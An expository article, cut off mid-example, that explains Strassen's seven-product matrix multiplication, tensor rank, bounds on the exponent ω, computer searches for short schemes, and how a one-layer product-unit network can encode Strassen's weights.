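# Strassen-type matrix multiplication in trained neural networks

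## Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and matrix multiplication is the standard way to combine two matrices into a third. Computer graphics, the solution of linear equations and nearly all of machine learning depend on it. The ordinary rule uses n³ multiplications of numbers to multiply two n by n matrices. Volker Strassen's *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal* (1969) showed that fewer are enough, though mathematicians had long assumed otherwise. The saving comes entirely from a method for multiplying 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight.

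A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Researchers can train one on many pairs of matrices and their products until it multiplies new pairs correctly. The examples don't show how to multiply, so the network might have learned the ordinary rule, Strassen's trick or something else.

### The ordinary rule

Write A and B for the two matrices and C = AB for their product. To find the entry of C in row i and column j, go along row i of A and down column j of B, multiply the numbers in pairs, and add up the results:

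cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢₙbₙⱼ

For 2 by 2 matrices that makes four short sums:

- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

Each line has two multiplications and one addition, so the total is eight multiplications and four additions. This is the schoolbook method, which takes n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions for n by n matrices, according to the survey *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Bläser, 2013).

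For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of the product is 1·5 + 2·7 = 19. Calculating the other three entries the same way gives AB the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

### Seven multiplications

Strassen's method first adds and subtracts entries within A and within B, and only then multiplies. Its seven products, with their values for the example, are:

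| Product | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 · 13 = 65 |
| p₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | 7 · 5 = 35 |
| p₃ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 · (−2) = −2 |
| p₄ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 · 2 = 8 |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | 3 · 8 = 24 |
| p₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 · 11 = 22 |
| p₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) · 15 = −30 |

Four sums then rebuild the answer:

- c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19
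- c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ = −2 + 24 = 22
- c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ = 35 + 8 = 43
- c₂₂ = p₁ + p₃ − p₂ + p₆ = 65 − 2 − 35 + 22 = 50

The method works because unwanted terms cancel. For example, p₃ + p₅ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the standard formula for c₁₂. The other three entries can be verified the same way.

Strassen's method is not practical for simply multiplying two 2×2 matrices of numbers, because it uses seven multiplications and eighteen additions where the schoolbook method uses eight and four. A variant needs only fifteen additions, and Bläser notes that no method with seven multiplications can use fewer. Two years after Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd proved that seven multiplications is the minimum, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* recounts. Harry Lewis, who reprinted Strassen's paper in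 a 2021 anthology, thinks Strassen may have been trying to prove that n³ multiplications are necessary for n×n matrices, rather than looking for a faster method.

Both methods have the same general form. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov (2017), in *Strassen's 2 × 2 matrix multiplication algorithm*, write it as

AB = u₁(A)v₁(B)W₁ + u₂(A)v₂(B)W₂ + … + u₇(A)v₇(B)W₇

Here uₖ(A) and vₖ(B) are weighted sums of the entries of A and B, respectively, and Wₖ is a fixed 2 by 2 matrix that specifies which entries of the answer receive the k-th product, and with what sign. Mathematicians call any method of this form a bilinear algorithm. The schoolbook method is also a bilinear algorithm, with eight terms.

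Strassen's coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1, but many other seven-product algorithms exist. For any three invertible 2 by 2 matrices P, Q and R (matrices whose multiplication can be undone by another matrix), AB = P⁻¹[(PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹)]R, because each of the three matrices cancels with its inverse. Applying Strassen's formulas to the product in the square brackets gives a new set of seven products, usually with fractions as coefficients. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that every seven-product algorithm arises from Strassen's in this way. A network could therefore implement a correct seven-product algorithm with weights that look nothing like the table above.

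### Blocks within blocks

The seven products become useful when the entries are themselves matrices. Halving a 4 by 4 matrix in both directions gives a 2 by 2 arrangement of blocks, each a 2 by 2 matrix. The row-times-column rule still holds for blocks. It is less obvious whether Strassen's formulas do too, because some laws of arithmetic that hold for numbers fail for matrices. In particular, the order of the factors matters. In the example above, AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), while BA has the rows (23, 34) and (31, 46).

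Strassen's identity holds even when the entries of A and B do not commute. Each of the seven products has a linear combination of entries of A on the left and a linear combination of entries of B on the right. The proof expands these products and cancels like terms such as A₁₁B₂₂, without ever replacing A₁₁B₂₂ with B₂₂A₁₁.

An earlier method by Winograd shows what happens otherwise. It rests on the identity

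a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The term a₁a₂ involves only a row of A, so we can compute it once and reuse it for every column of B, and likewise reuse b₁b₂ for every row of A. For large matrices, this removes about half of the multiplications, whereas one step of Strassen's method removes one in eight. But expanding the bracket produces b₂a₂ where the answer requires a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrix blocks, so, as the blog post *a brief history of matrix product* (2012) explains, Winograd's method cannot be applied recursively to smaller blocks and can halve the multiplications only once.

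Strassen's method can call itself again and again. Split two n by n matrices into four blocks each, form the seven block products, and compute each of those by splitting again, until the blocks are single numbers. (If n is not a power of two, pad the matrices with zeros.) Let T(n) be the number of arithmetic operations this takes. One round consists of seven products of half the size and eighteen additions of blocks with (n/2)² entries each:

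T(n) = 7T(n/2) + 18(n/2)²

The last term grows like n², so T(n) = 7T(n/2) + O(n²). Each further level has seven times as many block products, and each addition involves a quarter as many entries, so the work spent on additions grows by a factor of 7/4 per level and the bottom levels dominate the total. After log₂n levels there are 7^(log₂n) multiplications of single numbers, which equals n^(log₂7), or about n^2.807. The additions sum to 6(7^(log₂n) − n²), so they grow at the same rate. With eight block products, the same argument gives 8^(log₂n) = n³, so splitting gives no improvement.

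For n = 1,024, which is ten halvings, the schoolbook method needs 8¹⁰ multiplications and Strassen's needs 7¹⁰, about 26 percent as many. The additions spoil part of this:

| Method for n = 1,024 | Multiplications | Additions | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 1,073,741,824 | 1,072,693,248 | 2,146,435,072 |
| Strassen, down to single numbers | 282,475,249 | 1,688,560,038 | 1,971,035,287 |
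| Strassen for six levels, then schoolbook on 16 by 16 blocks | 481,890,304 | 626,189,568 | 1,108,079,872 |

If an addition takes as long as a multiplication, which Bläser says is roughly true of today's chips, the full recursion saves only 8 percent at this size. Stopping the recursion early saves almost half. Strassen's own proof also stops early, at blocks with between 16 and 32 rows. The number of block products, seven or eight, still determines the power of n, so theorists count multiplications and mostly ignore other operations. Other schemes bring the power below 2.807. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that puts the lowest possible power at 9/4, which OpenAI released in November 2026 with a version for the proof checker Lean.

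### What a neural network does

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. For 2 by 2 matrix multiplication, the inputs are the eight entries of A and B, and the outputs are the four entries of AB. Between them are hidden units, usually arranged in one or more layers. A typical hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple fixed function to this weighted sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs are weighted sums of the hidden units' results. In another design, a hidden unit multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries, which is the form of a Strassen product. The number of hidden units in a layer is its width, which the designer chooses beforehand and which stays fixed during training.

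Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, often the average squared error. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a network might have one weight, w, and output w times its input. If the input is 3, the correct output is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 3 and the squared error is 9. The slope of the loss is 2·(3 − 6)·3 = −18, so w should increase. Subtracting 0.01 times the slope from w raises it to 1.18, which brings the output to 3.54 and the squared error to about 6.05. Real training repeats such steps many thousands of times, on many weights at once and with new examples.

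Training usually starts from small random weights. If all hidden units in a layer began with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and stay identical. Because the starting weights are random, two training runs on the same examples can end with different weights, and one may succeed where the other gets stuck. Experimenters therefore repeat a run from several random starts.

A loss of this kind measures error and nothing else. The number of multiplications a network performs does not enter into it.

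### Three questions that sound alike

Strassen's method and neural networks meet in several places, and it is easy to take evidence about one for evidence about another.

Engineers ask whether chips should use Strassen's method to run a network. A large network spends most of its computing time on matrix products, and the chip can compute these by any correct method, regardless of what the network has learned. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, built software that uses Strassen's method on several kinds of processor, and it ran 7.59 to 17.85 percent faster than the standard libraries. The main obstacle was memory, because the block sums are themselves large tables, and moving them to and from memory can cancel the time saved by doing fewer multiplications.

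Rounding is another, less obvious difficulty. Strassen's unwanted terms cancel only if the arithmetic is exact, but language models often run on 8-bit numbers. The rows of a matrix in such a model stand for successive positions in a text, so Strassen's block sums mix earlier positions with later ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied two levels of Strassen (49 block products in place of 64) to a model with 14 billion weights, and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 34.58 to 18.75 percent. Two repaired versions brought the accuracy back to about its old level, but they changed their choice on 5.83 and 10.00 percent of the questions when the researchers replaced only text that should not have influenced the answer. The researchers fixed this by doing the mixing in whole numbers, which do not round. The results then matched ordinary 8-bit integer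 multiplication to the last bit, and a serving system handled 1.2 to 5.6 percent more work than on its usual 8-bit path. All of this concerns running a network that is already trained, using an algorithm that people chose and programmed in.

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor used a neural network to search for new algorithms of Strassen's kind. The network plays a single-player game in which each move adds one product to a multiplication scheme, and it scores better the fewer moves it needs. After training, AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's algorithm within minutes, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. The network outputs the algorithm move by move. Its weights encode skill at the game, and the network is not itself used to multiply matrices of numbers.

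Research on Strassen-type multiplication in trained networks examines which algorithm a network's weights carry out once it has learned from examples to take two matrices and return their product. The weights could in principle carry out Strassen's algorithm, since *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) expresses it as a network and uses that network as the template for one that learns. Experiments have to determine whether gradient descent reaches such weights from a random start. Checking the network's answers is not enough, because a network that multiplies every pair of matrices correctly might use seven products, eight, or fifty, so the products have to be counted inside the network.

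## The fewest products possible, and how short schemes are found

The number of products a trained network uses is hard to interpret without knowing the fewest needed. That minimum is seven for 2 by 2 matrices. For 3 by 3 matrices, the classical results show only that it is from 19 to 23, inclusive. Mathematicians study the minimum by writing matrix multiplication as a table of numbers and asking how few simple tables add up to it.

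### Matrix multiplication as a table

The multiplication of two 2 by 2 matrices, A and B, can be described by a three-dimensional table with one cell for each choice of an entry from A, an entry from B and an entry from their product C. A cell holds a 1 if the A entry times the B entry is a term in the formula for the C entry, and a 0 if not. The cell for a₁₂, b₂₁ and c₁₁ holds a 1, because c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Every cell that pairs a₁₁ with b₂₂ holds a 0, because a₁₁b₂₂ is not a term in the formula for any entry of C. The table has 4 · 4 · 4 = 64 cells and eight ones, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method. For n by n matrices, it has n⁶ cells and n³ ones.

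A table with several directions is called a tensor, and this one is the matrix-multiplication tensor. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) write it as ⟨n, n, n⟩. More generally, ⟨n₁, n₂, n₃⟩ is the tensor for multiplying an n₁ by n₂ matrix by an n₂ by n₃ matrix.

The simplest nonzero tensors come from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, by putting u[x] · v[y] · w[z] into the cell at position (x, y, z). They have rank one. Every product in a bilinear algorithm corresponds to one of them. Suppose an algorithm has r products, and let the lists uₖ, vₖ and wₖ hold the weights that link product number k to the entries of A, B and C:

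c[z] = Σₖ wₖ[z] · (Σₓ uₖ[x] a[x]) · (Σ_y vₖ[y] b[y])

Multiplying out the brackets, the term a[x]b[y] turns up in c[z] with the coefficient Σₖ uₖ[x] vₖ[y] wₖ[z]. The correct coefficient is whatever the matrix-multiplication tensor T has in that cell. So the algorithm is right for all matrices exactly when

T[x, y, z] = u₁[x]v₁[y]w₁[z] + … + uᵣ[x]vᵣ[y]wᵣ[z]

in every cell. The argument also runs backwards: any way of writing T as a sum of r rank-one tensors gives an algorithm with r products. The smallest r for which this is possible is the tensor rank of T.

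Strassen's third product shows how the cells work out. It is p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), and it enters c₁₂ and c₂₂ with a plus sign. Its rank-one tensor therefore has four nonzero cells:

| Cell | Value from p₃ | Value in T | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂ | +1 | 1 | nothing to repair |
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂ | −1 | 0 | p₅ adds 1 |
| a₁₁, b₂₂, c₂₂ | −1 | 0 | p₁ adds 1 |
| a₁₁, b₁₂, c₂₂ | +1 | 0 | p₆ subtracts 1 |

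Three of the four cells are wrong on their own, and other products correct them. A short scheme relies on many such corrections, which is why people find short schemes hard to guess.

Finding a scheme now means finding numbers that satisfy one equation per cell. There are 64 equations in 84 unknowns for 2 by 2 matrices with seven products, 729 equations in 621 unknowns for 3 by 3 matrices with 23 products, and 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns for 4 by 4 matrices with 48 products. Each equation contains products of three unknowns, so the methods for linear equations do not apply. The rank of a matrix is easy to compute, but Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

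### Small matrices

One scheme is enough to set an upper limit on the rank, but proving a lower limit requires ruling out every shorter scheme, whatever its coefficients. The lower limits proved so far tend to be well below the number of products in the best known schemes.

Seven products are the fewest possible for multiplying 2 by 2 matrices. Winograd proved that seven are necessary, and John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr published a proof in 1971 for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For 3 by 3 matrices, the schoolbook method uses 27 products. Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 in 1976, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. His general formula gives a lower bound of 34 for 4 by 4 matrices.

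The best 4 by 4 schemes depend on the number system. Two levels of Strassen's method use 7 · 7 = 49 products in any number system. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but it works only modulo 2, because some unwanted terms appear twice and cancel only where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a 48-product scheme for complex numbers. Later that year Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic applied a change of basis to it, the same kind of transformation that turns Strassen's scheme into other seven-product schemes. This turned the complex coefficients into ordinary fractions, so the scheme also works for real numbers.

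| Matrices | Schoolbook | Proven necessary | Shortest scheme described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 (Strassen, 1969) |
| 3 by 3 | 27 | 19 | 23 (Laderman, 1976) |
| 4 by 4, modulo 2 | 64 | 34 | 47 (AlphaTensor, 2022) |
| 4 by 4, complex numbers | 64 | 34 | 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) |
| 4 by 4, real numbers | 64 | 34 | 48 (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) |

News reports often described AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme as the first improvement since 1969. Mentat's *Strassen, minus one* traces this description to retellings of the original announcement, in which DeepMind claimed only to improve on the best known method "in this setting". The qualification matters because Winograd's old identity already multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications: 32 for the sixteen entries, eight for the rows of A and eight for the columns of B. That identity works for numbers but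 not for blocks, whereas AlphaEvolve's scheme works for both.

Saving a single product matters because a scheme can be applied to blocks within blocks. Used this way, a scheme with r products for n by n matrices needs about N^(log r / log n) multiplications for large N by N matrices. With 48 products for 4 by 4 matrices, the exponent is 2.792, compared with Strassen's 2.807. For N = 1,024, this means 48⁵ = 254,803,968 multiplications, almost ten percent fewer than Strassen's 282,475,249. The best-known 3 by 3 scheme, Laderman's, uses 23 products and has an exponent of 2.854, so it is worse than Strassen's for large matrices. A 3 by 3 scheme would need 21 products to beat Strassen's.

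### The exponent, 1969 to August 2026

Amanov and colleagues define the exponent ω as the greatest lower bound of the powers τ for which the rank of ⟨n, n, n⟩, the fewest products needed to multiply two n by n matrices, grows no faster than n^τ. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries. Any finite scheme gives an upper bound through Strassen's recursion. If n by n matrices of some fixed size need at most r products, then n^ω ≤ r. Strassen's own scheme uses 7 products for 2 by 2 matrices, so ω ≤ log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807.

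It took mathematicians about a decade to find better starting points. They discovered that approximate schemes are good enough, because their errors can be removed with extra work that does not affect the exponent. Arnold Schönhage also found that doing two unrelated matrix multiplications together can take fewer products than doing them separately. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) gives the general formula. In one instance, a column of four numbers times a row of four needs 16 products, and a row of nine times a column of nine needs nine. Even approximate schemes can't use fewer for either multiplication alone, but one approximate scheme does both with 17 products instead of 25. Schönhage also proved an inequality that turns such a combined scheme into a bound on the exponent ω. Here it gives 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, which forces ω below 2.55.

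Strassen's laser method of 1986 went further by using tensors in which several matrix products overlap. He started with the problem of computing q outputs of the form x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, where the x's belong to one input and the y's to the other. Computing them directly takes 2q products, but an approximate scheme needs only q + 1. For a small number λ, the scheme computes (x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) for each i, subtracts the common term x₀y₀, and divides by λ. The result is the desired output plus an error of λxᵢyᵢ.

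This closely resembles a row of two numbers times a 2 by q matrix, and it would give ω < 2.322 if it were one. But y₀ would have to be in the row while belonging to the other input. The same index acts as a row index in one half of the tensor and as a column index in the other, which Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd called "schizophrenic". Strassen took a high power of the tensor and deleted parts of it until the remaining matrix products no longer overlapped. The deletion weakened the bound to ω < 2.479.

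Coppersmith and Winograd brought the bound to 2.376 in 1990 with a different starting tensor. Li remarks that more than three decades of refinement then changed only the third decimal place. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, by Emilien Dupont and colleagues, made the latest of these refinements in August 2026, reaching 2.371177. This approach had little room left for improvement, since Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had shown in 2015 that a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's tensors, cannot get below 2.3078.

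### Nine fourths from polynomials

OpenAI passed that barrier within weeks. A preprint dated 24 September 2026 proved ω < 2.258 for complex numbers, and one dated 2 October proved ω ≤ 9/4. OpenAI published the 9/4 proof on 6 October, as part of a large release of mathematics produced by an unreleased model. Li attributes the advance to a way of handling tensors that share one of their three directions. Applying it once to Strassen's starting tensor from the 1980s gives the bound of 2.322 that had looked like wishful thinking.

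The derivation of 9/4 starts with polynomial multiplication. Multiplying 1 + 2t by 3 + 4t the ordinary way takes four multiplications. Three are enough if we evaluate both polynomials at t = 0, 1 and −1 and multiply the values, which gives 1 · 3 = 3, 3 · 7 = 21 and (−1) · (−1) = 1. The product is the only polynomial of degree two with those values, 3 + 10t + 8t². In general, multiplying polynomials with a and b coefficients needs a + b − 1 products instead of ab.

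Matrix products are already present in polynomial products in a trivial form, since a constant times a polynomial with b coefficients is a number times a list of b numbers. The task is to pack many such pieces into few polynomial products. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version of OpenAI's packing that one can follow with school algebra. Suppose we want the products AP₁, AP₂, …, AP_(c+1) of one polynomial A with c + 1 others, using only c polynomial multiplications. Form the differences

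Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁ for j = 1, …, c

and multiply each by A. Shift the j-th result by j − 1 places and add them all up. Neighbouring terms cancel, and the sum is AP₁ − z^c · AP_(c+1). If c is large enough, its two parts don't overlap. So AP₁ can be read off at one end, and the individual differences then yield AP₂, AP₃ and so on in turn.

On its own this gains nothing. It saves one multiplication, but every Eⱼ has one more coefficient than the P's, and the extra length adds at least as much work as was saved. The gain comes from using the gap between the two parts of the sum. Pass fills it by adding to each difference one coefficient of another polynomial Q, multiplied by a small parameter ε. This puts a run of coefficients from the middle of AQ, multiplied by ε, in the gap. Dividing by ε recovers them, and Q's contribution to the other results disappears as ε goes to zero. Now c multiplications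 give c + 2 results, still with one extra coefficient each.

For instance, if A and the P's have ten coefficients each and c is 30, thirty multiplications with polynomials of ten and eleven coefficients give 31 complete products and part of another. The number of results grows by a factor of 1 + 2/30 and the length by a factor of 1 + 3/30.

Those two small factors, compounded many times over, decide the exponent. Pass applies the packing in many variables at once and then in all three dimensions of a matrix product, after a further step that lets the left polynomials differ from one another. With 6d variables, and d large, one round of the construction multiplies the side of the matrices by roughly (1 + 2/c)^(4d) and the number of scalar products by roughly (1 + 3/(c − 1))^(6d). The power relating the two is the ratio of their logarithms:

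(6/4) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, lower than any exponent the laser method had achieved, and for c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, both logarithms approach the small fractions inside them, so their ratio tends to 3/2 and the whole expression tends to 3/2 · 3/2 = 9/4. This result depends on fast polynomial multiplication, in which the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the polynomials' length. With schoolbook multiplication it would grow with the square of the length, and the exponent would be 4.5, higher than the 3 of ordinary matrix multiplication.

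OpenAI's 13-page proof did not produce an algorithm. As *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes, it bounds certain numerical measures of tensors and uses a theory of Strassen's to conclude that good schemes must exist. Several mathematicians reworked the result within weeks. Amanov and colleagues extended it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual four operations). Pass and Shpilka both gave explicit algorithms, Shpilka in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof for every field, replacing Strassen's measures with a quantity that Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced.

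The bounds also apply to rectangular matrices. Multiplying an n by √n matrix by a √n by n matrix takes only slightly more than n² operations, which is about the time needed to write down the answer, while the schoolbook method takes n^2.5. Amanov and colleagues, who established these bounds, also proved that no combination of the techniques in the proof can bring the exponent for square matrices below 9/4, but left open whether other techniques could.

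### Why the exponent cannot be lower

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω equals 9/4 over every field. Many theorists had been sure that ω was 2. Earlier lower bounds on the number of products, such as Bläser's 2.5n², exceeded n² only by a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never believed there was a strong argument for 2, but was still shocked that anyone could prove a bound above it. Aaronson had thought that proving such a bound might be nearly as hard as separating P from NP.

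The proof, which Maier outlines, assumes an algorithm with a power below 9/4 and derives a contradiction. It uses networks of small tensors, each connected to at most three bits, that together test whether all the words in a list are different. The assumed algorithm would make it possible to compress such a network repeatedly. A separate theorem shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, even when one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. Enough rounds of compression would shrink a network below that size.

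The Lean proof covers the exponent for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an outside rebuild of the proof's 592 files, which two separate checking programs accepted. OpenAI's manuscript also allows division and gives a bound for each fixed size, which is not part of the Lean version. Under that bound, multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, not counting additions.

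This bound is far too low to be useful for the matrices in a typical neural network experiment. Rounded up, it is 3 for 2 by 2 matrices, 6 for 3 by 3 and 12 for 4 by 4. Strassen's inequality gives a better bound for bilinear algorithms. Since n^ω ≤ r for any scheme with r products, r must be at least n^(9/4). This raises the bounds to 5, 12 and 23, still well below the 7, 19 and 34 that older arguments give. n^(9/4) exceeds 2.5n² only from n = 40.

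The upper bound is no more help at these sizes. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the theorists' term for a method whose advantage begins only at absurdly large inputs. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, ignoring any constant factor. A network that multiplies 3 by 3 matrices should be compared with 23, the fewest products of any scheme in the table above, and knowing ω does not tell us whether 22 is possible.

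### Searching by logic and by small steps

Schemes for small sizes mostly come from computer search. The simplest version works modulo 2, so every unknown coefficient is either 0 or 1. The equations for the cells then become logical conditions, and a SAT solver can search for true-or-false values that satisfy them all. If it finds a scheme, a further calculation can often add the signs needed for the scheme to hold for ordinary whole numbers.

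The search is hard because a scheme with 22 products for 3 by 3 matrices has 594 unknown coefficients, which can be filled in 2⁵⁹⁴ ways. Marijn Heule, Manuel Kauers and Martina Seidl made it manageable by fixing some of the coefficients in advance and leaving the rest to the solver. They found no scheme with 22 products, but *New ways to multiply 3 × 3 matrices* (2021) reports more than 17,000 with 23 that cannot be turned into one another by a change of basis or similar symmetry. Researchers had previously known of only a handful. De Groote proved that 2 by 2 matrices have in effect one shortest scheme. Because 3 by 3 matrices have thousands of schemes with 23 products, the fewest found so far, there is no particular reason to expect that a network that reached 23 would have learned Laderman's.

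Flip graphs, which Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer introduced in 2022, start from a correct scheme and change it without ever making it wrong. Suppose two products have the same left factor X. One is XY, and it goes into some entries of the answer with weights w. The other is XY′ and goes in with weights w′. The pair can be replaced by

- X(Y + Y′), with weights w
- XY′, with weights w′ − w

The second product subtracts exactly the extra XY′ that the first now contributes, so the total stays correct. This change, called a flip, keeps the number of products the same, but the new scheme may allow flips that the old one didn't. Occasionally two products come to agree in two of their three parts, which allows a reduction. For example, if w′ equals w, the second product above gets weight zero everywhere and can be dropped. A computer makes millions of random flips to find such reductions.

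The walk needs no learning, and it competes well with methods that do. In October 2022 AlphaTensor's best scheme for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 had 96 products. Kauers and Moosbauer started from that scheme and reduced it to 95 within days. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the walk to schemes with a built-in symmetry, which leaves far fewer unknowns, and found schemes with 93 products for 5 by 5 matrices and 153 for 6 by 6, over any field.

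### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

In AlphaTensor's single-player game, the board is a tensor that starts as the matrix-multiplication tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists u, v and w, with entries from a small set such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and subtracts their rank-one tensor from the board. The player wins when the board contains only zeros. Each move in a won game gives one product of a correct algorithm.

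For 4 by 4 matrices, each move sets 48 numbers with five options each, which makes about 10³³ possible moves, whereas a chess player has a few dozen to choose from. A neural network therefore suggests promising moves and estimates how many more a position will need, while a tree search tries out continuations. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues described the system in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). Breaking a tensor into rank-one parts is hard, but adding up random rank-one parts is easy and gives a position with a known solution. They trained the network on such positions as well as on its own games.

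AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for programs that find multiplication schemes. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each variant, and the better variants become the basis for further changes. For matrix multiplication, the starting program was an ordinary numerical optimiser. It fills the lists u, v and w with random numbers, then uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the sum of their rank-one tensors and T.

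Optimisers of this sort tend to get stuck, or to end near a solution with coefficients like 0.4983 that match T only approximately, whereas the scheme has to be exact. AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser's loss function and how it chose its starting values and took its steps. It added noise to help the search escape when stuck, and a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards whole and half numbers so that they can be rounded. The version that found the 48 products used complex coefficients and was the result of 15 successive changes to the code. After rounding, the scheme can be checked with simple arithmetic, as each of 4,096 cells must come out as exactly 0 or 1.

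AlphaEvolve's algorithm, like AlphaTensor's, is an output of the program. Its 48 products are written as 48 triples of lists, which another program can use without the weights of any language model involved in finding them. AlphaEvolve's optimiser comes closest to a network learning to multiply, because it adjusts the coefficients of a scheme by gradient descent. But people specified what kind of object to look for and how many products to allow. Its loss also compares the result with T, a complete statement of the rule for multiplying matrices, whereas a network that learns from examples gets only pairs of matrices and their products.

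## How a network layer can carry out a fast algorithm

A bilinear algorithm can be written as a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit, called a product unit, computes a weighted sum of A's entries and another of B's entries, then multiplies the two. Each output is a weighted sum of the units' results. The lists u, v and w that describe one product of the algorithm become the weights into and out of one unit.

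### Strassen's weights

Let vec A be the entries of A written in one column, row by row: a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁, a₂₂. In the notation of *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, a product-unit network computes

vec C = Fᵀ[(Hᵀ vec A) ⊙ (Kᵀ vec B)]

Column k of H holds unit k's weights on the entries of A, and column k of K holds its weights on the entries of B. Row k of F holds the weight of the unit's result in each entry of C. The raised T swaps rows and columns, so Hᵀ vec A lists one weighted sum of A's entries per unit. The symbol ⊙ denotes the elementwise product, which multiplies two lists position by position, so (2, 3) ⊙ (4, 5) = (8, 15).

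These are the weights for Strassen's method:

| Unit | Weights on a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁, a₂₂ (column of H) | Weights on b₁₁, b₁₂, b₂₁, b₂₂ (column of K) | Weights into c₁₁, c₁₂, c₂₁, c₂₂ (row of F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
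| 6 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The table has 84 numbers, which are the 84 unknowns in the equations for a seven-product scheme. Suppose A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and B has rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The network then computes:

- Hᵀ vec A = (5, 4, 2, 3, 2, −1, −3)
- Kᵀ vec B = (3, 1, 2, 4, 2, 5, 7)
- elementwise product = (15, 4, 4, 12, 4, −5, −21)

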